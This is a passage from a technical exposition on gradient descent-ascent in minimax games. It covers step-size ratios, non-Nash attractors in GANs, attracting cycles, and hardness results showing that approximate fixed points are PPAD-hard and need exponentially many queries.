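This is below 1 when α < 1/21, so updates that start nearby converge as long as β is below 2/21, or about 0.095. The x-player's curvature pushes the pair outwards at a rate proportional to α, and the y-player's curvature pulls it back at a rate proportional to β, so the pull is stronger when β is large enough relative to α.

In the mirror-image game x² + 5xy + y², the origin is a local maximin point and attracts the updates only if the x-player is faster. The ratio of the step sizes thus works rather like an order of play, in which the faster player is the follower because it has time to respond before the other has moved far.

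A strict local Nash equilibrium attracts the updates for every ratio β/α, provided both steps are small enough. Unequal steps are equivalent to equal steps in rescaled variables. Rescaling multiplies H_xx and H_yy by positive numbers, which preserves the signs of the curvatures, so the point is still a strict local Nash equilibrium.

Jin and colleagues show that for any fixed ratio, some game has a strict local minimax point that doesn't attract the updates. With one variable each and a negative a, the ratio must exceed −a/d, so any fixed ratio fails when the y-player's curvature is weak enough. They also show that for any fixed ratio, some game has an attracting point that is neither local minimax nor local maximin. The origin in the four-variable example is such a point for equal steps. The first half of the example requires a ratio below 2 and the second half a ratio above ½, so the origin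 attracts the updates when the ratio is between ½ and 2 and repels them when it is outside that range.

### When the ratio grows

Jin and colleagues then let the ratio β/α grow without limit, keeping the steps small enough for each ratio. They prove that every strict local minimax point attracts the updates once the ratio is large enough. Conversely, any point that attracts the updates for arbitrarily large ratios is either a strict local minimax point or a degenerate point, where H_yy is not invertible.

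The proof tracks the eigenvalues, measured in units of the x-player's step, as the ratio grows. They split into two groups. One group approaches the eigenvalues of S, and the other grows like the ratio times the eigenvalues of −H_yy. For −x² + 5xy − y², S is 10.5 and −H_yy is 2. At a ratio of 100, the two eigenvalues are 11.2 and 186.8, close to the predicted 10.5 and 200. For all the eigenvalues to have positive real parts in the limit, S must be positive definite and H_yy negative definite. These conditions are sufficient for a local minimax point.

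The exception for degenerate points is necessary. For f(x, y) = ½x² + xy + y⁴, H_yy is zero at the origin and the two conditions become α > 0 and 1 > 0, so the origin attracts the updates for every ratio. But f(0, y) = y⁴, so y = 0 is the y-player's worst choice when x = 0.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, replace the limit with finite ratios, which a program can run. They prove that if S and H_yy are both invertible at a fixed point, the point attracts the updates for all ratios above some finite threshold exactly when it is a strict local minimax point. They compute the exact threshold as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives at the point. If the matrix has no such eigenvalue, a strict local minimax point attracts the updates at every ratio. When each player has one variable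 and a is negative, the threshold is the value −a/d found above.

A second theorem covers points that attract the updates when the step sizes are equal but are not strict local minimax points. These points become unstable once the ratio of step sizes exceeds some finite value. The theorem as stated omits the condition that H_yy is invertible, but the example with y⁴ shows that such a condition is needed. The ratio that Fiez and Ratliff construct is only an upper estimate, so a point may become unstable at a smaller ratio.

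Both thresholds depend on the second derivatives at the points the players are trying to find, so they are hard to use in advance. Choosing a huge ratio to be safe slows convergence. For −x² + 5xy − y², with the best step sizes for each ratio, the eigenvalues imply that reducing the distance to the fixed point by a factor of 1,000 takes about 570 steps at a ratio of 2, 28 at a ratio of 10, 57 at 100 and 650 at 1,000. Convergence is slow at a small ratio because the spiral is barely damped, and at a large ratio because the x-player must take tiny steps.

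Fiez and Ratliff report a similar problem in practice with schedules in which the ratio grows forever. The faster player settles too quickly and progress stalls. In a GAN, the discriminator can then stop giving the generator useful gradients. Their guarantee for noisy gradients needs only a fixed ratio above the threshold and a single sequence of shrinking step sizes, but it is local and may cover only a very small region of starting points.

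### Two meanings of "stable"

Balduzzi and colleagues call a fixed point stable if the symmetric part of J is positive semidefinite at every point in some neighbourhood, and they prove that such fixed points are local Nash equilibria. This is consistent with the counterexample above, which uses a different definition of stability. In a minimax game the symmetric part consists of H_xx and −H_yy, so their definition makes f convex in x and concave in y near the point. The conclusion then follows in much the same way as for convex-concave games.

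Stability in this sense neither implies attraction nor follows from it. For −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, the updates converge to the origin even though it isn't stable in this sense, because the symmetric part has diagonal entries −0.25 and 1. For xy, the symmetric part is zero, so the origin counts as stable, but the updates move away from it. Papers also differ on the sign of J. Jin and colleagues use the opposite sign, so the eigenvalues at an attracting point have negative real parts in their version.

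### Measurements on trained networks

Small games can't show how common non-Nash attractors are in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for them in trained GANs. They trained two kinds of GAN on each of three datasets: 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, MNIST's handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10's small photographs. One kind used the original "non-saturating" losses, which are not zero-sum. The other, WGAN-GP, had a discriminator loss that included a penalty on the discriminator's gradients.

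At the best point of each run, they first checked that V was small. They then computed the largest eigenvalues of J, to see whether the point attracts, and of each player's own Hessian, to see whether it is a local Nash equilibrium. For a network, these matrices are too large to store, but computing their largest eigenvalues requires only matrix-vector products.

Most of the end points looked attracting, since the computed eigenvalues of J had positive real parts. Exceptions included WGAN-GP on the mixture data, where some real parts were negative although the generator performed about as well. Many eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts, so the rotation seen in toy games also appears in real networks.

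None of the end points was a local Nash equilibrium. The generator's Hessian always had clearly negative eigenvalues, so the generator could have lowered its loss by changing only its own parameters. The same was true of the discriminator for the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10. The generators were still good by the standards of the time. On MNIST, the two kinds of GAN reached inception scores of 8.97 and 9.46, compared with 9.9 for real digits.

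The evidence against a nearby strict local Nash equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for attraction. One clearly negative eigenvalue rules out such an equilibrium, so the largest eigenvalues suffice for that. Showing attraction would require showing that all the eigenvalues of J have positive real parts, and the uncomputed ones might not.

The runs also didn't use plain simultaneous GDA. Berard and colleagues trained on the mixture data with extragradient and on the images with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, or a version of Adam with an extragradient step. When they tried plain gradient steps on the mixture data, the gradient never settled. The measurements therefore fit the theory of non-Nash attractors, but they don't show how often simultaneous GDA would reach one.

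Berard and colleagues compare the situation to a ball on a saddle-shaped surface. The ball rolls off if the saddle is still, but if the saddle rotates fast enough, the ball stays trapped near the centre because each downhill direction turns uphill before the ball gets far. Physicists use the same principle to trap ions with electric fields. In the game, the discriminator's updates rotate the generator's loss surface.

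### Cycles that attract

The updates may also stay bounded without approaching any fixed point. In the gradient flow of xy, every circle around the origin is a cycle, but none of them attracts, because a player who starts slightly farther out stays slightly farther out. Other games have a cycle that draws the players in from both sides. One is

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy + y²/2 − y⁴/4

Here V = (x³ − x + y, −x − y + y³), which is zero only at the origin. Both players' curvatures have the wrong sign there, so a = d = −1, and the origin repels the updates for every ratio of step sizes. Let r be the distance from the origin. One simultaneous step changes r² by

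2η(r² − x⁴ − y⁴) + η²‖V‖²

Since x⁴ + y⁴ is at most r⁴, the first term is never negative when r is at most 1, so every step from that region, except from the origin, leads outwards. Since x⁴ + y⁴ is at least r⁴/2, the first term is negative when r exceeds √2. For small η, it outweighs the second term from just beyond that radius, so steps from there lead inwards unless the start is very far out. The players end up in a ring that contains no fixed point and go round it forever, at an average distance of about 1.15 from the origin when η is small.

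The gradient flow of this game has the cycle too, so the cycle isn't a side effect of the step size. Unequal steps can't make the updates converge either, because the only fixed point never attracts them. The convex-concave game x⁴ + xy − y⁴ also leads to an orbit, but that orbit shrinks onto the equilibrium as η goes to zero.

Even if a large ratio makes every attracting fixed point a local minimax point, and random starts avoid the unstable fixed points, the players can still end on a cycle, as Fiez and Ratliff say explicitly. When the gradients are noisy and the steps shrink suitably, the classical theory they use guarantees only that the players approach a set on which the flow can return to any of the set's points with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. Such a set can be a fixed point or a cycle.

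### Methods that reach only local Nash equilibria

Someone who accepts only Nash equilibria as solutions can try to change the updates so that nothing else attracts them. Mazumdar and colleagues trace the non-Nash attractors to the antisymmetric part of J, which holds the interaction. At such a point the symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue and would push the players away, but the interaction holds them in place. Their method, local symplectic surgery, removes the interaction near fixed points. Where J is invertible, its simplest form replaces V with

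½(V + JᵀJ⁻¹V)

At a fixed point, the derivative of this field is ½(J + Jᵀ), the symmetric part of J. Its eigenvalues are all positive only if H_xx is positive definite and H_yy is negative definite, so strict local Nash equilibria are the only fixed points that meet this condition. The eigenvalues are also real, so the players don't spiral near these equilibria.

For the counterexample −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, the new field is (−x/4, y). y still returns to 0, but x now moves away from it, so the method no longer converges to the origin, which is a solution on the sequential view.

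Inverting J takes too much computation for a neural network, so the practical version keeps an extra vector v and uses gradient steps to move it towards a solution of Jv = V. The players move more slowly, along ½(V + Jᵀv). This requires multiplying J and Jᵀ by vectors, which takes computation of the same order as a gradient.

The guarantee assumes that no eigenvalue of J at a fixed point has a zero real part, and that the two terms in the new field do not cancel where V is nonzero. The game xy violates both assumptions. In that game, JᵀJ⁻¹V = −V everywhere, so the simplest form of the method never moves the players from their starting point. Mazumdar and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely in high dimensions, and give a version that rules it out by adding a time-varying term.

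They tested the method on a two-variable game with four attracting points, three of them local Nash equilibria. Simultaneous GDA reached all four from different starts, while the new method reached only the three equilibria. Their GAN evidence comes from a single small example, in which the generator had to imitate eight clusters of points on a circle. After 20,000 iterations from the same initial weights, the GAN trained with the new method had learned the target distribution, while the one trained with simultaneous GDA showed mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in the data.

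Mazumdar and colleagues give counterexamples in which two earlier adjustments, consensus optimization and the symplectic gradient adjustment, converge to points that are not local Nash equilibria. Both methods use second derivatives to reduce rotation. Balduzzi and colleagues, who introduced the symplectic gradient adjustment, had left fixed points with curvature of both signs to future work. Jin and colleagues cite another Hessian-based method, by Leonard Adolphs and others, whose stable points are exactly the local Nash equilibria.

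Local symplectic surgery can be slow because the non-Nash attractors of gradient descent-ascent become saddles of the new updates, and the players may linger near them before escaping. It can still cycle far from any fixed point, and in a game with no local Nash equilibrium, such as the one with the ring, it has no equilibrium to converge to. Mazumdar and colleagues add that a diverging run doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists, since the players may never have come close enough to one.

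## How hard it is to find a fixed point

Players who end up on a cycle don't reach a fixed point, but another method might. Several methods reliably find one in convex-concave games. For other games on a bounded set, no known method efficiently finds even an approximate fixed point in every case, and results from 2026 give strong reasons to think that no such method exists.

Let each player control d numbers between 0 and 1, so that z = (x, y) lies in a cube with 2d dimensions. A point z is an ε-approximate fixed point of projected GDA if one step of size 1 moves it by at most ε:

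‖z − P(z − V(z))‖ ≤ ε

Here P moves each player to the nearest allowed point. Fixing the step size at 1 loses no generality, because multiplying f by η has the same effect as using a step of size η. The problem must allow some error because a game may have only irrational fixed points. For example, with f(x, y) = x³/3 − x/2, x stops moving only at 1/√2.

### Why one always exists

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a cube into itself has at least one fixed point. This is easy to see with one variable, where the graph of a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

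The projected update is such a map, so it has an exact fixed point whether or not f is convex-concave. If f is L-smooth, the update increases distances by a factor of at most L + 1, so every point close enough to the exact fixed point is an approximate fixed point.

The theorem doesn't show where the fixed point is. An obvious way to look for it is to divide the cube into small cells and test the centre of each one. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes 484 tests when each player has one variable and more than 10³⁶ when each has ten.

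### What an approximate fixed point guarantees

Daskalakis and colleagues connect approximate fixed points to a weak form of local Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain γ or more by moving at most δ while the other stays fixed. They call this an approximate local min-max equilibrium, which differs from the sequential notion of Jin and colleagues.

At an exact fixed point, no allowed move gives a player a first-order gain. Smoothness limits the remaining gain to ½Lδ², which is less than γ if δ < √(2γ/L). Every fixed point therefore qualifies when δ is this small. If the gradient of f is never longer than G, an ε-approximate fixed point qualifies too, as long as

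(G + δ + ε)ε + ½Lδ² ≤ γ

The reverse also holds with suitable tolerances. For L = 1, if neither player can gain ε²/49 by moving at most ε/7, the point is an ε-approximate fixed point. The two search problems are equally hard, apart from such changes in accuracy.

The guarantee is weak. In the game (x − y)² on the unit square, the y-player's choice at (½, ½) is the worst possible, but the point still qualifies for γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.09 because the y-player gains only 0.0081 by moving 0.09. For a δ as large as the whole cube, qualifying points may not exist, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether they do is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any yes-or-no question for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes".

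Fixed points are hard to find even though they are a weak kind of solution. Local Nash equilibria and local minimax points are all fixed points, so a method that always returned one of those would also always find a fixed point.

### Why minimisation is easier

Suppose that a single player minimizes an L-smooth function f on a cube by projected gradient descent with step size 1/L. The descent inequality still holds in a projected form: each step lowers f by at least (L/2) times the squared length of the move, as Daskalakis and colleagues prove. The total drop can't exceed the difference between the starting value and the minimum, so the moves can't all stay long. After at most

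2L(f(x₀) − min f)/ε²

steps, some move has length at most ε/L, which means that the gradient mapping has length at most ε. For L = 1, a total drop of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 steps, with ten variables or ten million.

In a game, f may rise again after it falls, so this argument gives no limit on the number of steps. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with long paths on which each move benefits the player who makes it. If both players are minimizing f, its value falls along the whole path, so it roughly indicates how far they have come. If one player is maximizing f, the same values can recur repeatedly, and the path can wind through the whole space or form a loop.

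Without constraints, this difficulty can be avoided, at least when f is smooth and bounded. V has the same length as the full gradient of f, so both players can run gradient descent on f until that gradient is small. In the game sin(x + y), where simultaneous GDA never converges from most starting points, this quickly leads to a line of fixed points. These are hardly solutions to the game, because f is −1 on that line, the worst value for the y-player.

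Joint descent also fails on a cube, where a fixed point may lie on the boundary with a nonzero gradient. For x − y on the unit square, joint descent leads to (0, 1), while the only fixed point of projected GDA is (0, 0). A point with a small gradient may not exist, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even with a tolerance of 1/24.

The proof turns a logical formula into a function. Each clause of the formula gets a weight w and a polynomial that equals the probability that the clause fails when each variable i is true with probability xᵢ. The function is the sum of each weight times its polynomial, so its slope in a clause's weight is the probability that the clause fails. If every clause fails with probability below 1/24 and shares variables with at most six others, a theorem from probability theory guarantees that some assignment satisfies the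 whole formula.

### The class PPAD

Projected GDA always has an approximate fixed point, so asking whether one exists is trivial, and NP-hardness is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. Complexity theorists instead compare such search problems with a puzzle called End-of-a-Line.

A network of one-way links has 2ⁿ nodes, each labelled with a string of n bits. Every node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. A short program computes the next and previous node for any label. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends.

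Such a node must exist because a line with a start must also have an end. But following the line to its end may take almost 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, a computer checking a billion nodes per second would need about 40 trillion years.

PPAD is the class of search problems that a computer can translate into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it in this way, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, and so is finding Nash equilibria of two-player non-zero-sum games with finitely many moves. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would yield algorithms for all of them. But nobody has proved that PPAD differs from P, the class of problems with polynomial-time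 algorithms.

Because the projected update is a Brouwer map, finding its approximate fixed points is in PPAD. It was harder to determine whether minimax games, whose field V has a restricted form, can encode every problem in PPAD.

### When constraints tie the players together

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate fixed point can be PPAD-hard if the choices allowed to one player may depend on what the other has chosen. The problem is already hard with two variables per player when the required accuracy may be exponentially fine. With many variables, it is hard even when 1/ε and L grow only polynomially in d.

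Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, found a much simpler proof. They start from a variational inequality on a cube, with an arbitrary field F in place of V. Solving it is PPAD-hard even if F(z) is a matrix times z plus a constant vector. They then define the game

f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩

and require every coordinate of x to stay within a small distance Δ of the same coordinate of y. The two halves of V are

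F(x) + J_F(x)ᵀ(x − y) and F(x)

where J_F is the matrix of first derivatives of F. Since x is close to y, both halves are close to F(x), and both players want to move in the direction −F(x). The tie can stop only one of them in each coordinate. If both want to increase a coordinate and x is already Δ ahead, y is still free to move. The players therefore come to rest only near solutions of the original problem.

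Without the constraint tying x to y, the game can have fixed points that don't solve the original problem. For example, the solutions for F(z) = ½ − z on [0, 1] are 0, ½ and 1. The corresponding game is f(x, y) = (½ − x)(x − y), with V = (½ − 2x + y, ½ − x). If x and y can be any numbers between 0 and 1, then (¼, 0) is a fixed point, because V is (0, ¼) there and y can't go below 0. But ¼ isn't one of the three solutions. Requiring |x − y| ≤ 0.01 rules out this point.

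The functions in this proof are quadratic in x and linear in y. Games that are concave in y have efficient algorithms when no constraint ties x and y together, so the hardness here comes from the constraint. The proof doesn't cover games in which each player has a separate allowed set, as is usual in GANs and adversarial training.

In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) came closer to that case. They study games in which swapping the players reverses the sign of f, so that f(x, y) = −f(y, x), and prove that finding an approximate fixed point with x = y is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic f. If the players in such a game run simultaneous GDA from a point with x = y and use the same step size, they always make the same move, so x stays equal to y. Unless PPAD equals P, they therefore can't be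 sure of getting close to a fixed point in polynomial time. This argument doesn't apply to methods that treat the players differently, such as alternating GDA.

### Removing the tie

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed that gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player may choose any point of the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, again with 1/ε and L bounded by fixed powers of d.

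Hardness proofs for games that aren't zero-sum often rely on imitation. One player chooses y to try to match the other player's x, while the other chooses x to try to match F(y). At an equilibrium both succeed, so y = x = F(y), and y is a fixed point of F. But in a zero-sum game, any reward that draws y towards x is also a penalty that drives x away from y.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore use the distance between the players' variables to encode information, rather than forcing the players together. They begin with Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a logical circuit with loops. Each node takes the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", and each gate restricts its output when its inputs are 0 or 1. In the game, every node has a block of x-variables and a block of y-variables. The node counts as 1 if the blocks are far apart and as 0 if they are close.

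Each node also has a term like ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, multiplied by the value that its gate should output. If that value is 0, the term vanishes and the remaining terms bring the blocks together, as required. If it is 1, the blocks may move apart, which is also correct. Otherwise they stay close, so the players are in the same position as under the old constraint, and x gives a solution of the variational inequality for F. Every approximate fixed point therefore yields a solution to either the circuit puzzle or the variational inequality, and both are PPAD-hard.

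Bernasconi and Castiglioni explain why a term that is zero whenever x = y can't rule out all fixed points where the blocks are close together, which would have been a simpler approach. At any point with x = y, the two players' slopes are opposite, so descent for one and ascent for the other give the same move. Brouwer's theorem, applied to that shared move, gives a fixed point with x = y. Because Bernasconi and Castiglioni can't remove this fixed point, they make it hard to find.

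Each node also feeds other gates, so changing its blocks changes those gates' outputs, which adds an unwanted multiple of x − y to the players' slopes. To cancel it, the construction gives each node n copies of its blocks and adds Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² to f for copy i. The numbers Mᵢ are evenly spaced from negative to positive, and each serves as a guess at the unwanted coefficient.

A large coefficient remains in any copy with a bad guess. Whatever the coefficient's sign, one of the two players gains by closing the gap, so the gap is small. Adding up these gaps shows that the unwanted coefficient grows only like log n, while the range of the guesses grows like n. With enough copies, some guesses are nearly right, and those copies behave as intended.

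### Counting queries

PPAD-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PPAD ≠ P. It also applies to games whose formula the algorithm can inspect. One can instead treat f as a black box and count queries, each of which returns the value of f and its gradient at a point the algorithm chooses.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. For an ε that shrinks as a fixed power of 1/d, every algorithm needs at least 2^(dᶜ) queries on some game where f lies between −1 and 1 on the cube and both f and its gradient are 1-Lipschitz. Here c is a positive constant. The theorem relies on no unproved assumption and holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries. Access to second derivatives, or to derivatives of any fixed higher order, doesn't help.

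The proof adapts the February construction, which gave no query bound because an algorithm can read the whole circuit without making any queries. Bernasconi and colleagues add a gate whose output comes from a hidden function, and they replace the variational inequality with a smooth Brouwer map built from the same function. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989 that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points can take exponentially many queries, and the new proof extends that bound to minimax games.

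The query bound is exponential only in a weak sense. In the construction, d grows as the twelfth power of the number of circuit nodes, while the exponent in the bound grows as the cube root of that number. The exponent therefore grows like d to the power 1/36, which is about 1.8 for a billion variables, ignoring constants. The theorem rules out any guarantee that is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but it gives no useful query count for a game of realistic size. It also leaves open whether, for each fixed ε such as 0.01, some algorithm needs only polynomially many queries in d.

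### Quadratic games and games with two variables

The functions in these proofs are complicated, but the problem is also hard for simple ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) shows that it is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials on the cube, again with 1/ε bounded by a fixed power of d. This holds even if f contains no squared variable and each variable appears in at most three terms. The problem is easy if f has degree one, so two is the lowest degree at which it is hard. The paper first proves the result for cubic polynomials, then replaces each cubic term with a quadratic one in extra variables that has nearly the same effect on the players' slopes.

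For a quadratic f, V is a linear function plus a constant. Without constraints, finding a fixed point means solving a system of linear equations, which is easy. On the cube, each variable can be at 0, at 1 or in between, and each combination gives a different system. With 20 variables per player, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations. Because 2d + 1 gradient queries are enough to determine V everywhere, the difficulty is purely computational, and no exponential lower bound on the number of queries can hold for quadratic games.

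At the other extreme, each player may have only one variable. For this case on the unit square, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (October 2026) prove in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate fixed point is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD. In the standard puzzle for CLS, the lines also carry a number that rises at every step, so they can't form loops. Finding an approximate fixed point of projected gradient descent is complete for CLS when the accuracy may be exponentially fine. The two-variable result rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, unless every problem in CLS has a polynomial-time algorithm. It doesn't show that the game is PPAD-hard.

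Kalavasis and colleagues also prove, without any assumption, that every deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε on some smooth game on the square. A single player with one variable needs far fewer. If the slope points inwards at both ends of the interval, repeatedly halving the interval locates a point of zero slope to within a millionth in about 20 evaluations. With a second player, an accuracy of a millionth requires at least on the order of 1,000 queries. The problem is still tractable, since testing a grid of cells takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², and such a search becomes infeasible only in high dimensions.

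### What remains tractable

The lower bounds apply to all algorithms, including variants of simultaneous GDA that alternate the steps, look ahead, add momentum or vary the step sizes. Unless PPAD equals P, none of them can have a polynomial guarantee that covers every smooth game on the cube. If an algorithm can access f only through queries, no such guarantee is possible even if PPAD equals P.

These are worst-case results, and games with more structure can be easier. Bernasconi and colleagues report that when the players have separate allowed sets and f is convex-concave, an algorithm can find an approximate global solution with a number of queries polynomial in d and log(1/ε). If f is concave in y but not convex in x, the number is polynomial in d and 1/ε. In that case, an algorithm can efficiently compute the y-player's best reply to any x and minimize the value of f after that reply,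 much as in an ordinary minimization problem.

Finding a fixed point may also be easy for a particular neural network. The hard games contain circuits built to hide a solution, and nothing suggests that a GAN's loss has such a structure. Network weights usually have no bounds either, while the theorems concern games played on cubes. If the loss is smooth and bounded, gradient descent on both players' weights reaches an approximate fixed point in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it would do so by training the discriminator to fail.
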